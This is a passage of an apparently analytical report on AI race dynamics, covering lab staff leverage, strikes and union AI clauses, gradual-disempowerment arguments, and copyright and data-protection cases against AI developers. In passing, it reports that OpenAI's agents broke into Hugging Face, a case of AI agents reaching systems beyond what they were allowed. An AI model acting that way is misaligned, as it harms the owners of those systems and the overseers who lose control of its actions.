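A lab needs skilled researchers as well as land and electricity to build its next model, and researchers can quit much faster than the lab can replace them. Screenwriters who fear that AI will replace them lack this leverage over labs because they can withhold work only from film studios.

### What a refusal is worth

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two parties will divide a gain that neither can get alone. Suppose a firm and its workers can produce 100 together. If they fail to agree, the firm can make 20 and the workers can earn 10 elsewhere, and these amounts are their outside options. Nash's rule picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. When the parties can split the money however they like, each gets its outside option plus half of what is left over.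 Here 70 is left over, so the firm gets 55 and the workers get 45.

Now suppose that automation lets the firm make 70 without its workers. Only 20 is left over, so the firm gets 80 and the workers get 20. They are as productive as before and nobody has lost a job, but the firm needs them less and pays them less. (All the numbers are invented.)

In general, the workers get

(*G* + *w* − *f*)/2,

where *G* is the joint gain, *w* the workers' outside option and *f* the firm's. The formula assumes that both sides know all three numbers, in which case they would settle at once and nobody would ever strike. Real strikes happen partly because each side has to guess how long the other can hold out.

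### Lab staff against their employers

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Haydn Belfield, whom Reis cites, attributes the success of such campaigns partly to AI workers' shared culture.

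Google's employees changed who worked on Project Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir. The employees' influence over Google later weakened. In 2024 the company fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with Israel, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

The same problem returned in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to refuse these uses too, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The signatories needed the labs to act together, because when one lab refuses, another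 can take its place. OpenAI still reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, though OpenAI said the agreement kept limits on both uses.

OpenAI's staff had won a much bigger victory in November 2023, though they were not campaigning for caution. On 17 November the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board left.

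The bargaining formula shows why the board lost. The board's outside option was a lab with almost no staff, worth perhaps 5 out of 100, while the staff could do much the same work at Microsoft, worth perhaps 80. With those values, the formula gives the staff 87.5 of the 100.

OpenAI's board had a duty to put the mission of benefiting humanity ahead of any investor, and it could overrule the company's managers. The staff used their leverage to defeat the board. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned share sale, valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, that the dismissal had put in doubt. A race model that treats a lab as a unitary actor would miss this episode, but a modeller who adds the staff shouldn't assume that they will slow the lab down.

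Employees who worried about safety mostly left. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic, and OpenAI dissolved the team. This is the least useful form of what Hirschman called "exit" for slowing a race, because a rival gained the researcher OpenAI lost.

Staff also know things that outsiders don't. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking labs not to punish people who disclose risks. California's AI law now protects some employees who do so. In the two-lab game, a single whistleblower can do what the auditors do.

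### A letter that employers signed too

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 267 anonymous signatories. The total passed 1,200 the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

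The letter warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." It doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. It argues that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, which is a Prisoners' Dilemma.

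The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so it was hardly a staff revolt against management. None of them promised to stop work if Washington ignored the request. A simultaneous strike at every lab would, in principle, address the dilemma, because no lab would fall behind the others. Katja Grace suggested something similar in 2022. But the strike would have to include Chinese labs, and the staff would have to give up a great deal. According to *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026), many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to be worth tens of millions of dollars or more. People that rich can afford to quit, but if their wealth is in unsold shares, a slowdown could cost them a fortune.

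Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea of being able to slow down, while Meta declined to comment. Altman said on a podcast the same day that the industry might have to pace development. But according to Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he also said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training, so that pause can't be attributed to the letter.

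Other people repeated the phrase and the demand in *Pacing the Frontier*. On 4 September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws told the labs, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), that coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, had also wanted labs to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government. In November OpenAI took a small step in that direction. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, it published how its models' perplexity (a measure of how badly they predict text) in early training had improved over time, and it proposed that labs use this figure for pacing.

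The government has done less. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the government's centre for assessing AI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and that by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The article also reports that President Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks. Neither the force nor the report amounts to the tools that the signatories asked for.

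### Strikes and contract clauses

American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days starting in May 2023, and film and television actors for 118 days starting in July. Both groups wanted better pay and also won terms on AI.

Under the writers' contract, AI can't count as a writer and its output can't count as source material. Without that rule, a studio could have given a writer an AI-generated draft and paid her the lower rate for a rewrite. Studios can't require a writer to use AI, and must tell her if they give her AI-generated material. The actors' contract requires consent and payment for digital replicas. It doesn't ban wholly synthetic performers, but a studio that wants to use one in a role that a human would otherwise play must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

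In the bargaining example, clauses like these keep the studio's outside option low. If AI would raise that option from 20 to 70, a rule that prevents the studio from using AI leaves the workers 25 better off and the studio 25 worse off. A studio that already had such a tool would want a lot in return for giving it up. In 2023 AI couldn't write a usable film script, so the studios were giving up something they didn't yet have, and the unions could win the clauses with smaller concessions.

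The disadvantage of moving early is that contracts expire. The writers' contract ran out on 1 May 2026 and the actors' on 30 June, so both unions had to renegotiate the AI terms after three years of rapid improvement in the tools. The actors' union had floated a fee for using synthetic performers, nicknamed the "Tilly tax" after the AI-generated "actress" Tilly Norwood. A fee can strengthen workers' bargaining position as much as a ban. If it takes 50 of the 70 that a studio could make without its workers, the studio's outside option falls back to 20 and the workers get 45 again, even though the studio never pays the fee.

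Video game actors, who struck over AI from July 2024 to mid-2025, won the unusual right to suspend their consent during a strike to new material made with their digital replicas. Without that right, a company could keep working with replicas of striking actors.

Dockworkers have more leverage than either group because a few tens of thousands of them handle much of a country's trade. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and returned to work with a promised 62% pay rise over six years. Automation was harder to settle, and they reached an agreement on it in January 2025. The contract, which runs to 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and allows semi-automated cranes only with job protections.

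All these clauses limit how a particular employer uses AI, and none limits how AI is developed. The labs didn't sign the contracts, so they can still train whatever models they like. A studio that can't replace its writers may buy less from a lab, but a lab with customers in other industries will lose little revenue. The writers' union did reserve the right to object to training AI on its members' scripts, and authors have taken that dispute to court. A lab's own staff, by contrast, can refuse to develop a model.

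A strong union in one industry lowers the prize for winning the race by whatever the lab would have earned there, so a modeller can represent the union by subtracting that amount from the prize. The amount would have to be large to change a lab's choice between speed and safety, so union contract clauses would need to cover much of the economy, as a law can.

### Laws on AI and dismissal

Few laws so far protect workers whose employers want to replace them with AI. The European Union's directive on platform work, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to put into national law, requires a human to make any decision to close a delivery rider's or driver's account. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Both measures concern software that decides whom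 to dismiss, so an employer could comply with either by having a human manager dismiss a whole department and replace it with an AI product.

Since March 2025, New York has asked employers to state whether automation is a reason for a mass layoff, but it doesn't forbid such layoffs. Tribunals in China have gone further in some cases, ruling that adopting AI is not in itself a lawful reason to dismiss someone.

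### Why labour's leverage may fade

Some workers already see their outside options worsening while their employer's improve. Amazon employees who signed AECJ's *AI Open Letter* accuse the company of forcing them to use AI while "investing in a future where it's easier to discard us." Many Amazon employees write software, so they help build technology that may replace them.

An employer can gain this advantage long before it replaces anyone. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) describes how industrial machinery absorbed the knowledge of craftsmen, who had been hard to replace because managers didn't know how to do their jobs. The workers who then tended the machines were interchangeable, and their collective action had less effect. This account leaves out that some interchangeable workers organised very effectively. In the winter of 1936–37, car workers in Flint, Michigan, occupied General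 Motors plants that supplied many of the company's other factories, and the company had to recognise their union. These workers were easy to replace, but the company couldn't easily get them out of the plants. An occupation works less well against software that runs in a distant data centre.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from wages to political power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people to function. They think the second reason may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without that dependence.

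A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can refuse an order. If AI did this work and taxes came mainly from AI companies, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. In the bargaining example, the state takes the place of the firm, and its outside option is what it could do without the public's cooperation.

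This can happen without any AI seizing power, because companies and governments automate when their rivals do. Losses in one area also make losses in another harder to resist. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend that money lobbying against laws that would protect the workers, who have less money to fight back and fewer chances to strike.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares such a state to one that lives on oil. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people when doing so brings in taxes or profits, or when those people can threaten their hold on power. A government that gets its money from oil has less reason to build schools. Oil supplies about 75% of state revenue in Saudi Arabia, while all corporate taxes supplied 11.5% in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest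 watching the corporate tax figure. The curse has begun if governments come to depend on a few AI companies for revenue as some depend on oil.

They also apply the argument to the labs' own staff. Technology companies offered high salaries and free meals because good engineers were scarce and could leave. Unlike a star researcher, an AI that does the same job can be copied. It will also work on whatever its training allows, whereas a researcher with strong convictions is hard to buy off.

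If this is right, a constant penalty *p* for reckless labs is a poor way to represent popular pressure, because some of that pressure shrinks as the labs succeed. A modeller who set *p* from the pressure measured in 2023 would overstate the pressure at the end of the race. Workers who accept the argument have a reason to bargain now for lasting protections, such as laws or a share of ownership, while withholding their labour still gives them leverage.

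### Replies

Workers' pay can rise even as firms need them less. In the formula, it falls only if the firm's outside option grows faster than the joint gain and the workers' own outside option combined.

| Joint gain | Firm's outside option | Workers' outside option | Workers get | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 45 | 45% |
| 100 | 70 | 10 | 20 | 20% |
| 200 | 70 | 10 | 70 | 35% |
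| 200 | 180 | 10 | 15 | 7.5% |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 30% |

In the third row, AI doubles the two sides' combined output, and workers earn more than at the start despite receiving a smaller share. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) uses a different method and finds that something similar could happen in practice. It estimates that labour's share of income is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrialised economies it examined. It also warns that if workers own little of the capital, the political consequences could threaten democratic governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* also allows for growing wealth, and calls the result "relative disempowerment", in which people live well but decide less.

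The fourth row shows the case Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which AI produces nearly as much without people as with them. The fifth shows how a guaranteed income could change the outcome by improving workers' outside option. But somebody has to make the government keep paying it, even after workers have lost their other leverage.

The evidence about oil is also more disputed than the analogy suggests. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over time instead of comparing countries, and found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with damage to democracy. *Resources and Responsiveness* reports that political economists widely agree that a country's institutions are crucial to whether the resource curse appears. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and it has put much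 of the oil money into a fund worth more than $300,000 per person.

Drago and Laine accept the Norwegian case but think few countries can copy it. They also discuss Oman, where the government greatly expanded public services. They cite research that attributes such generosity in autocracies to credible threats of revolt, which AI surveillance might prevent. Their best answer to the Norwegian case is that an oil state still needs people to guard the wells and run the ministries. Oil is therefore a mild version of the problem, and Norway's success with it doesn't prove that good institutions would survive a severe one.

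A third reply is that votes don't depend on work. Retired people produce little that a government can tax, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. People who lose their jobs to AI would lose the ability to strike but could still vote, and they might vote more angrily. *What is Work For?* (2026) asks why welfare payments have failed to stop workers displaced by technology from drifting towards populist parties, and notes that work gives people much more than wages. If money doesn't placate them, the political pressure on labs could rise while the economic pressure falls. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections can continue after they have stopped deciding much, because politicians will rely on AI to draft the laws and explain them. That may be true, but it would happen after these workers had cast their votes.

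Other critics accept that ordinary people could lose influence but question where it would go. One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong found it more convincing as an account of a few people gaining power than of all humans losing control. The remedy would then be to spread the ownership of AI, which does not slow its development. Matthew Barnett, responding to Kulveit's (2025) post of *Gradual Disempowerment* on another forum, asked whether a peaceful loss of human power would even be bad. He noted that the aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. But the aristocrats lost influence to other people, and most of the population gained from the change. Critics and supporters disagree about whether AI successors would also leave most people better off.

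*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these gradual accounts for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. People who lose influence gradually have time to interrupt the process. The dockworkers saw automation coming and negotiated against it while they could still close the ports.

Timing may therefore matter more than whether the argument is right in the end. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Guggenheim that AI will probably displace about 10% of jobs within a decade. At that pace, most workers would still have their leverage during a race that the labs expect to be decided in a few years. But if AI companies are close to automating AI research, as *Pacing the Frontier* says they believe, lab staff, who are best placed to slow a lab by refusing to work, could be among the first to lose that leverage.

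## Copyright and data-protection cases against AI developers

The screenwriters' contract only reserved their union's right to object to AI training on its members' scripts. A writer who owns her copyright can sue over such training herself, without the support of a majority or a union, and even if no lab needs her labour. In August 2024 three American authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic for copying their books. A year later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to them and to the owners of several hundred thousand other books.

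### How a court differs from a regulator

A regulator can usually choose which companies to investigate, and can delay a case or drop one in return for a concession. A judge has much less freedom, because private parties start the lawsuit, choose the arguments and can end the case by settling, and the judge has to decide on the evidence they bring. In a model, the litigant is therefore the player, while the court is closer to a chance event whose odds both sides try to estimate.

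A government can restrain its own regulators to shield its AI industry, but it can't withdraw an author's lawsuit. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI against the New York Times and other publishers. Such a brief is only advisory, according to The Straits Times' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*. The Trump administration also tried to remove the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, shortly after her office published a cautious report on AI training. In June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend an order that lets her stay during the dispute over her removal, as Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation* (2026) reports.

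Governments have occasionally bargained away private claims. In 1981, as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran, the United States ended American companies' lawsuits against Iran and sent the claims to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*. Authors suing an American lab are probably at less risk of this than companies suing a foreign state, but Congress could still weaken the authors' claims by changing copyright law.

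### Bargaining before a ruling

As an invented example, suppose that a group of authors sues an AI lab for copyright infringement. Losing would cost the lab 100, a trial would cost each side 5, and both sides think the authors have a 30% chance of winning. The authors should accept anything above 25, and the lab should pay anything up to 35, so they have room to settle. If the authors instead put their chance at 50% and the lab puts it at 20%, the authors will want at least 45 and the lab will offer at most 25. They will then go to trial unless an early ruling brings their estimates closer together.

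A licence is a similar bargain made earlier. A lab that expects to be sued should pay up to 35 for permission, plus the value of anything it can't copy for itself, such as a private archive. If the courts held that all training was lawful, labs would have no reason to pay the 35, and publishers could charge only for access. Publishers and labs therefore have a stake in other people's lawsuits.

Many publishers sold licences before any American court had ruled on training a generative model. OpenAI signed deals with the Associated Press in July 2023, Axel Springer in December 2023 and News Corp in May 2024, the last reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 after licensing talks failed. In May 2025 the Times licensed its work to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. The threat of a judgment can explain only part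 of these prices, because several of the deals also let the buyer show current articles to its users.

### Fair use and market dilution

American copyright law generally requires permission to copy a protected work, with an exception for "fair use". Judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use
- the nature of the original work
- how much of it the user copied
- the effect on the market for the original, or on its value

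The first factor favours a use that is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose. Google's scanning of library books to make them searchable is a well-known example.

In AI cases, the hardest arguments are about the fourth factor. Suppose a romance novelist sells 10,000 books a year, then loses 3,000 of those sales to a flood of AI-written romances. None of the new books copies hers, so she can't sue over them. Under the theory of market dilution, the lost sales still count against the company that copied her novel to train the model.

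Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about this theory in rulings issued within two days of each other in June 2025. William Alsup, in the case against Anthropic, compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which also creates competition for authors. Vince Chhabria, in a similar case against Meta, rejected the comparison because a model lets one person produce countless competing works with very little effort.

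### Anthropic's pirated library

Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) recounts how Anthropic built its collection of books. In 2021 and 2022 the company downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. It later became less keen on training with them "for legal reasons", but kept the files. In spring 2024 it asked major publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and instead bought millions of printed books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

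Alsup held that training on the books was fair use. Scanning the books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy. But he found that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies, and he ordered a trial over those copies.

The authors had lost their argument about training, but the piracy ruling gave them a strong bargaining position. Hamit (2026) reports in *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5B copyright settlement* that Anthropic faced damages of up to $150,000 for each work it had wilfully infringed. Anthropic had pirated six of the books named in the lawsuit, so the three authors could have won at most $900,000, and few lawyers would fight a large company for years over that sum.

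In July 2025 Judge Alsup let the three authors represent other copyright owners in a class action. The eventual settlement covered about 482,000 books, for which the maximum damages would have been $72.3 billion. A class action largely removes the free-rider problem, because a few people can sue on behalf of everyone in the class who doesn't opt out.

The legal minimum for damages was $750 per work, or about $360 million in total. If Anthropic expected to pay either the minimum or the maximum, even a 1.6% chance of the maximum would have made $1.5 billion a reasonable price for avoiding a trial. Anthropic settled in August 2025, before the trial was due to start in December.

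Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) reports that the owners receive about $3,000 per book before fees and costs, and that they had claimed about 91% of the books by final approval. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave that approval on 20 July 2026. She rejected complaints that the sum was too small and awarded the authors' lawyers $101 million of the $187.5 million they requested. Some owners opted out and are suing separately, according to The Straits Times' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.9 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

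Under its settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but could keep the models it had trained. The settlement covers only Anthropic's conduct up to 25 August 2025 and doesn't cover what Anthropic's models produce (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). It therefore doesn't license future training.

### Meta wins on a weak record

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in the same court, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta, but his ruling reads more like a warning to AI companies. He wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances because it would dilute the market for those works. But the thirteen authors who sued presented no evidence that Meta's Llama models would dilute the market for their books. They mainly argued that Llama could repeat short passages and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees,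 and Chhabria rejected both arguments. Because this was not a class action, his ruling affects only those thirteen authors.

Chhabria had to decide the case on the parties' evidence, whereas a regulator with his views could have commissioned its own study of the market. A model that predicted rulings from judges' views alone would have predicted this one incorrectly.

The case also shows how a free alternative affects a negotiation, because piracy improved Meta's outside option so much that it no longer needed a licensing deal. Meta first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. The talks were difficult because individual authors usually held the necessary rights and only one publisher proposed a price. In spring 2023, after the matter reached chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on books from a pirate library. It gave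 up on licences after confirming that the library held most of what certain publishers were offering.

### The first appeal ruling

On 29 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, becoming the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. ROSS, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judgments. ROSS trained it on about 25,000 memos from a contractor, which had used thousands of headnotes to write the memos' questions. ROSS marketed the result as an alternative to Westlaw.

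The court held that ROSS's copying of the headnotes was not fair use. It found the use at most minimally transformative, since both products helped people find the law. ROSS could also have worked from the judgments themselves, which anyone may copy. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes the court's reasoning that "ease is not a justification for copying." Only the second fair-use factor, the nature of the copied work, favoured ROSS, because headnotes are mostly factual.

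The ruling offers limited guidance for generative AI companies. According to National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*, the judges called the dispute an ordinary copyright case and noted in a footnote that ROSS's tool couldn't write anything original. A chatbot has a much better claim to be transformative than ROSS's tool did.

The Third Circuit's treatment of licence fees is the part of its ruling most likely to matter for chatbots. The court took into account damage to a growing market for licensing headnotes for AI training, whereas Judge Chhabria had held that authors weren't entitled to such a market. Counting lost fees is circular, because a missing fee is a loss only if the copier needed permission, which is what the court has to decide. If other appeals courts count these fees even when a use is highly transformative, every licence a lab signs will help the next publisher show that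 a market exists. Labs would then have a reason to sign fewer licences, or to describe them as payments for access.

### The case against OpenAI in New York

The largest pending American case combines lawsuits by authors, the New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to decide without a trial whether the companies' AI training was fair use. They had completed their written arguments by 24 November, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), but Stein had yet to schedule a hearing.

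*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Judge Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The publishers' supporters include the actors' and writers' unions that went on strike in 2023, the Association of American Publishers and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. OpenAI's supporters include technology trade groups, but also the American Library Association, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Authors Alliance. A modeller who represented "the public" as one litigant would have to leave out the groups on one side.

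More copyright owners are suing while the case is pending. Nearly 400 news publishers sued OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2026, according to TheWrap's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Fight*. Suing now costs little compared with what owners could receive from a settlement if Stein rules against OpenAI. A ruling for OpenAI would weaken all these claims, although the losing side will almost certainly appeal.

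### Courts in other countries

The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* reports that Judge Amit Bansal refused the Indian news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI. ANI had submitted chatbot answers that resembled its articles, but most of those articles appeared after OpenAI had collected its training data, so the chatbot had probably found them by searching the web. Bansal provisionally found that an exception for private use and research covers training on copies from lawful sources, but not on copies from pirate libraries or paywalled pages accessed without permission. Alsup had drawn much the same line in practice under a different law.

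Canadian publishers have spent two years disputing which country's courts should hear their copyright case against OpenAI. OpenAI argued for an American court, but the Ontario Court of Appeal rejected that argument on 13 November 2026, according to Head Topics' *Ontario Court of Appeal allows Canadian publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI*, and no Canadian court has yet considered whether OpenAI's training was lawful.

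European judges disagree about whether a trained model is a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, because OpenAI's models could reproduce song lyrics. The court treated the lyrics stored in the models as copies. A week earlier, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that any of it took place in Britain.

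If only training can infringe copyright, a company can train its model in a country with permissive laws and sell it everywhere else. But if the model itself counts as a copy of works it was trained on, selling it in Germany may infringe German copyright no matter where the training took place.

European Union law has no general fair-use exception, but a 2019 directive allows companies to copy works for "text and data mining" if they have lawful access and the owner hasn't opted out. In 2025 a Budapest court hearing the Hungarian publisher Like Company's case against Google asked the European Court of Justice whether training a chatbot involves reproduction, whether the mining exception covers it, and who is responsible when a chatbot repeats part of an article. The Court of Justice's answers bind national courts throughout the Union, including the one in Munich.

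### Data protection

Data-protection law covers far more of the public than copyright does, because it applies to anyone whose personal information a company uses, not just to people who own creative works. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and people can object or complain. A private complaint may start a case, but an independent regulator usually decides it. The regulator can order a company to stop, or fine it up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

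Italy's data-protection authority acted first, ordering OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored access four weeks later, after publishing more information about its use of data, giving Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training, and adding an age check. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI appealed, saying the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later.

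In 2024 Meta announced that it would train its AI on European users' public posts. The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained in 11 countries, and in June Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish regulator that supervises it. That December, Europe's data-protection authorities agreed that a company might be able to train on personal data without consent if it had a "legitimate interest" and enough safeguards. Meta started training in May 2025, after telling users how to object. A court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop it.

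In 2024 Ireland's data-protection regulator took X, Elon Musk's social network, to court over posts it had used to train the chatbot Grok. X promised to stop using European users' posts it had collected over about three months.

Brazil's data-protection authority ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, then lifted the order about two months later in return for clearer notices and an easier way to object. In 2026, media groups took Meta to court in Brazil and Norway. According to The Rio Times, the groups say the courts suspended new terms for Facebook and Instagram. The newspaper's automated newsroom wrote the article without seeing the court files, so the Brazilian orders are weak evidence until someone confirms what they require.

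These regulators moved much faster than the copyright courts. Italy interrupted ChatGPT within four months of its launch, whereas the New York Times was still waiting for a ruling on fair use almost three years after it sued. The labs expect the race to last only a few years, so a timely order may restrain them more than a larger penalty years later. But regulators lifted or relaxed most of these orders once the companies offered notices and objection forms.

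### What the cases have cost

Anthropic's settlement was large for a company of its size. Alsup's ruling put its annual revenue at over $1 billion, but by August 2025 the company reported revenue at a rate of more than $5 billion a year. At that rate, the settlement equalled up to 30% of annual revenue, or less than four months' sales. Anthropic could pay in instalments over about two years. A week after the settlement became public, but before its size did, Anthropic announced $13 billion in new investment.

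| Case | Cost or interruption | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's settlement | $1.5 billion | Up to 30% of annualised revenue in August 2025 |
| Meta's proposed book licences, later abandoned | Up to $100 million | 3% to 5% of the generative AI revenue it expected in 2025 |
| Italy's fine on OpenAI, later suspended | €15 million | Under 0.5% of its reported 2024 revenue |
| Italy's order on ChatGPT | Four weeks | One country |
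| Meta's European pause | 11 months | Europeans' public posts, not all training |

The cases also affected how companies get data. Anthropic switched from pirated books to purchased ones before anyone sued it, and its internal doubts about piracy suggest that it foresaw the risk. HarperCollins agreed in 2024 to license some of its non-fiction to a technology company, reportedly Microsoft, for $5,000 a title over three years, split between author and publisher. Authors receive nothing when a second-hand book is sold, so Alsup's ruling, which brought them a large payment for past piracy, also gave labs a cheap way to avoid paying them again.

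No leading lab is known to have permanently withdrawn a language model because of a copyright or data-protection case. Smaller companies have conceded more. When the music-generation company Suno settled with Warner Music in November 2025, it said it would retire its existing models once it launched licensed ones. Its competitor Udio stopped letting users download songs after settling with Universal Music.

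### Is a lawsuit just a bill?

Many people on both sides think lawsuits will only make AI more expensive to develop, and Judge Chhabria agrees. He wrote that a company that loses on fair use will often just have to buy a licence, and would have to stop only if it couldn't or wouldn't pay. He called it "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse rulings would stop the technology, given the money at stake. Meta expected between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion in revenue from generative AI over ten years. The $100 million it once considered spending on books was about 0.02% of the lower figure.

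The two-lab game shows why such a payment does little for safety. Against a careful rival, a lab gets 3 for going fast and 2 for being careful. If it owes authors 1 either way, those payoffs fall to 2 and 1, so it still goes fast. A copyright payment depends on where a lab got its books, not on how carefully it tests its models, whereas the penalty *k* falls on a lab that causes a disaster. The payment can slow a lab only by leaving it with less to spend on computers and staff.

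This view fits the outcomes of the cases better than the risks the companies took. Damages of $72.3 billion would have been more than Anthropic had ever raised from investors. The New York Times has asked the court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models that contain its work. American judges don't grant such orders automatically, but in 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. European regulators have also said that they may order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model in some circumstances. A modeller who averages past settlements would leave out the small chance of a much worse result, which is part of why companies settle.

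### Who can afford to pay

The Justice Department argues that mandatory licences would help the largest technology companies, because smaller ones couldn't afford the fees. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the department's warning of an "oligopoly on LLM training", meaning the training of the large language models behind chatbots. The warning appears in a brief supporting one of the largest AI companies, but the problem could be real. At $3,000 each, the 482,000 books in Anthropic's settlement would cost a newcomer more than $1.4 billion, which OpenAI and Google could afford much more easily than a start-up could.

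The size of the barrier to entry depends on how courts and publishers set the price. If other courts follow Judge Alsup, a newcomer could buy and scan the same books. At a hypothetical $20 per book, this would cost under $10 million. Publishers could also charge a share of revenue, as music societies often do with radio stations, so a company with few customers would pay little. A flat fee per book would favour incumbents most.

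Legal costs may be a bigger obstacle to small companies than licences are. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in May 2020. ROSS blamed the expense of the lawsuit when it closed its service in January 2021, four years before any judge ruled on its fair-use defence. The lawsuit stopped development at ROSS, and would have done so even if the Third Circuit had later ruled in the company's favour.

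## Treating China as a single actor

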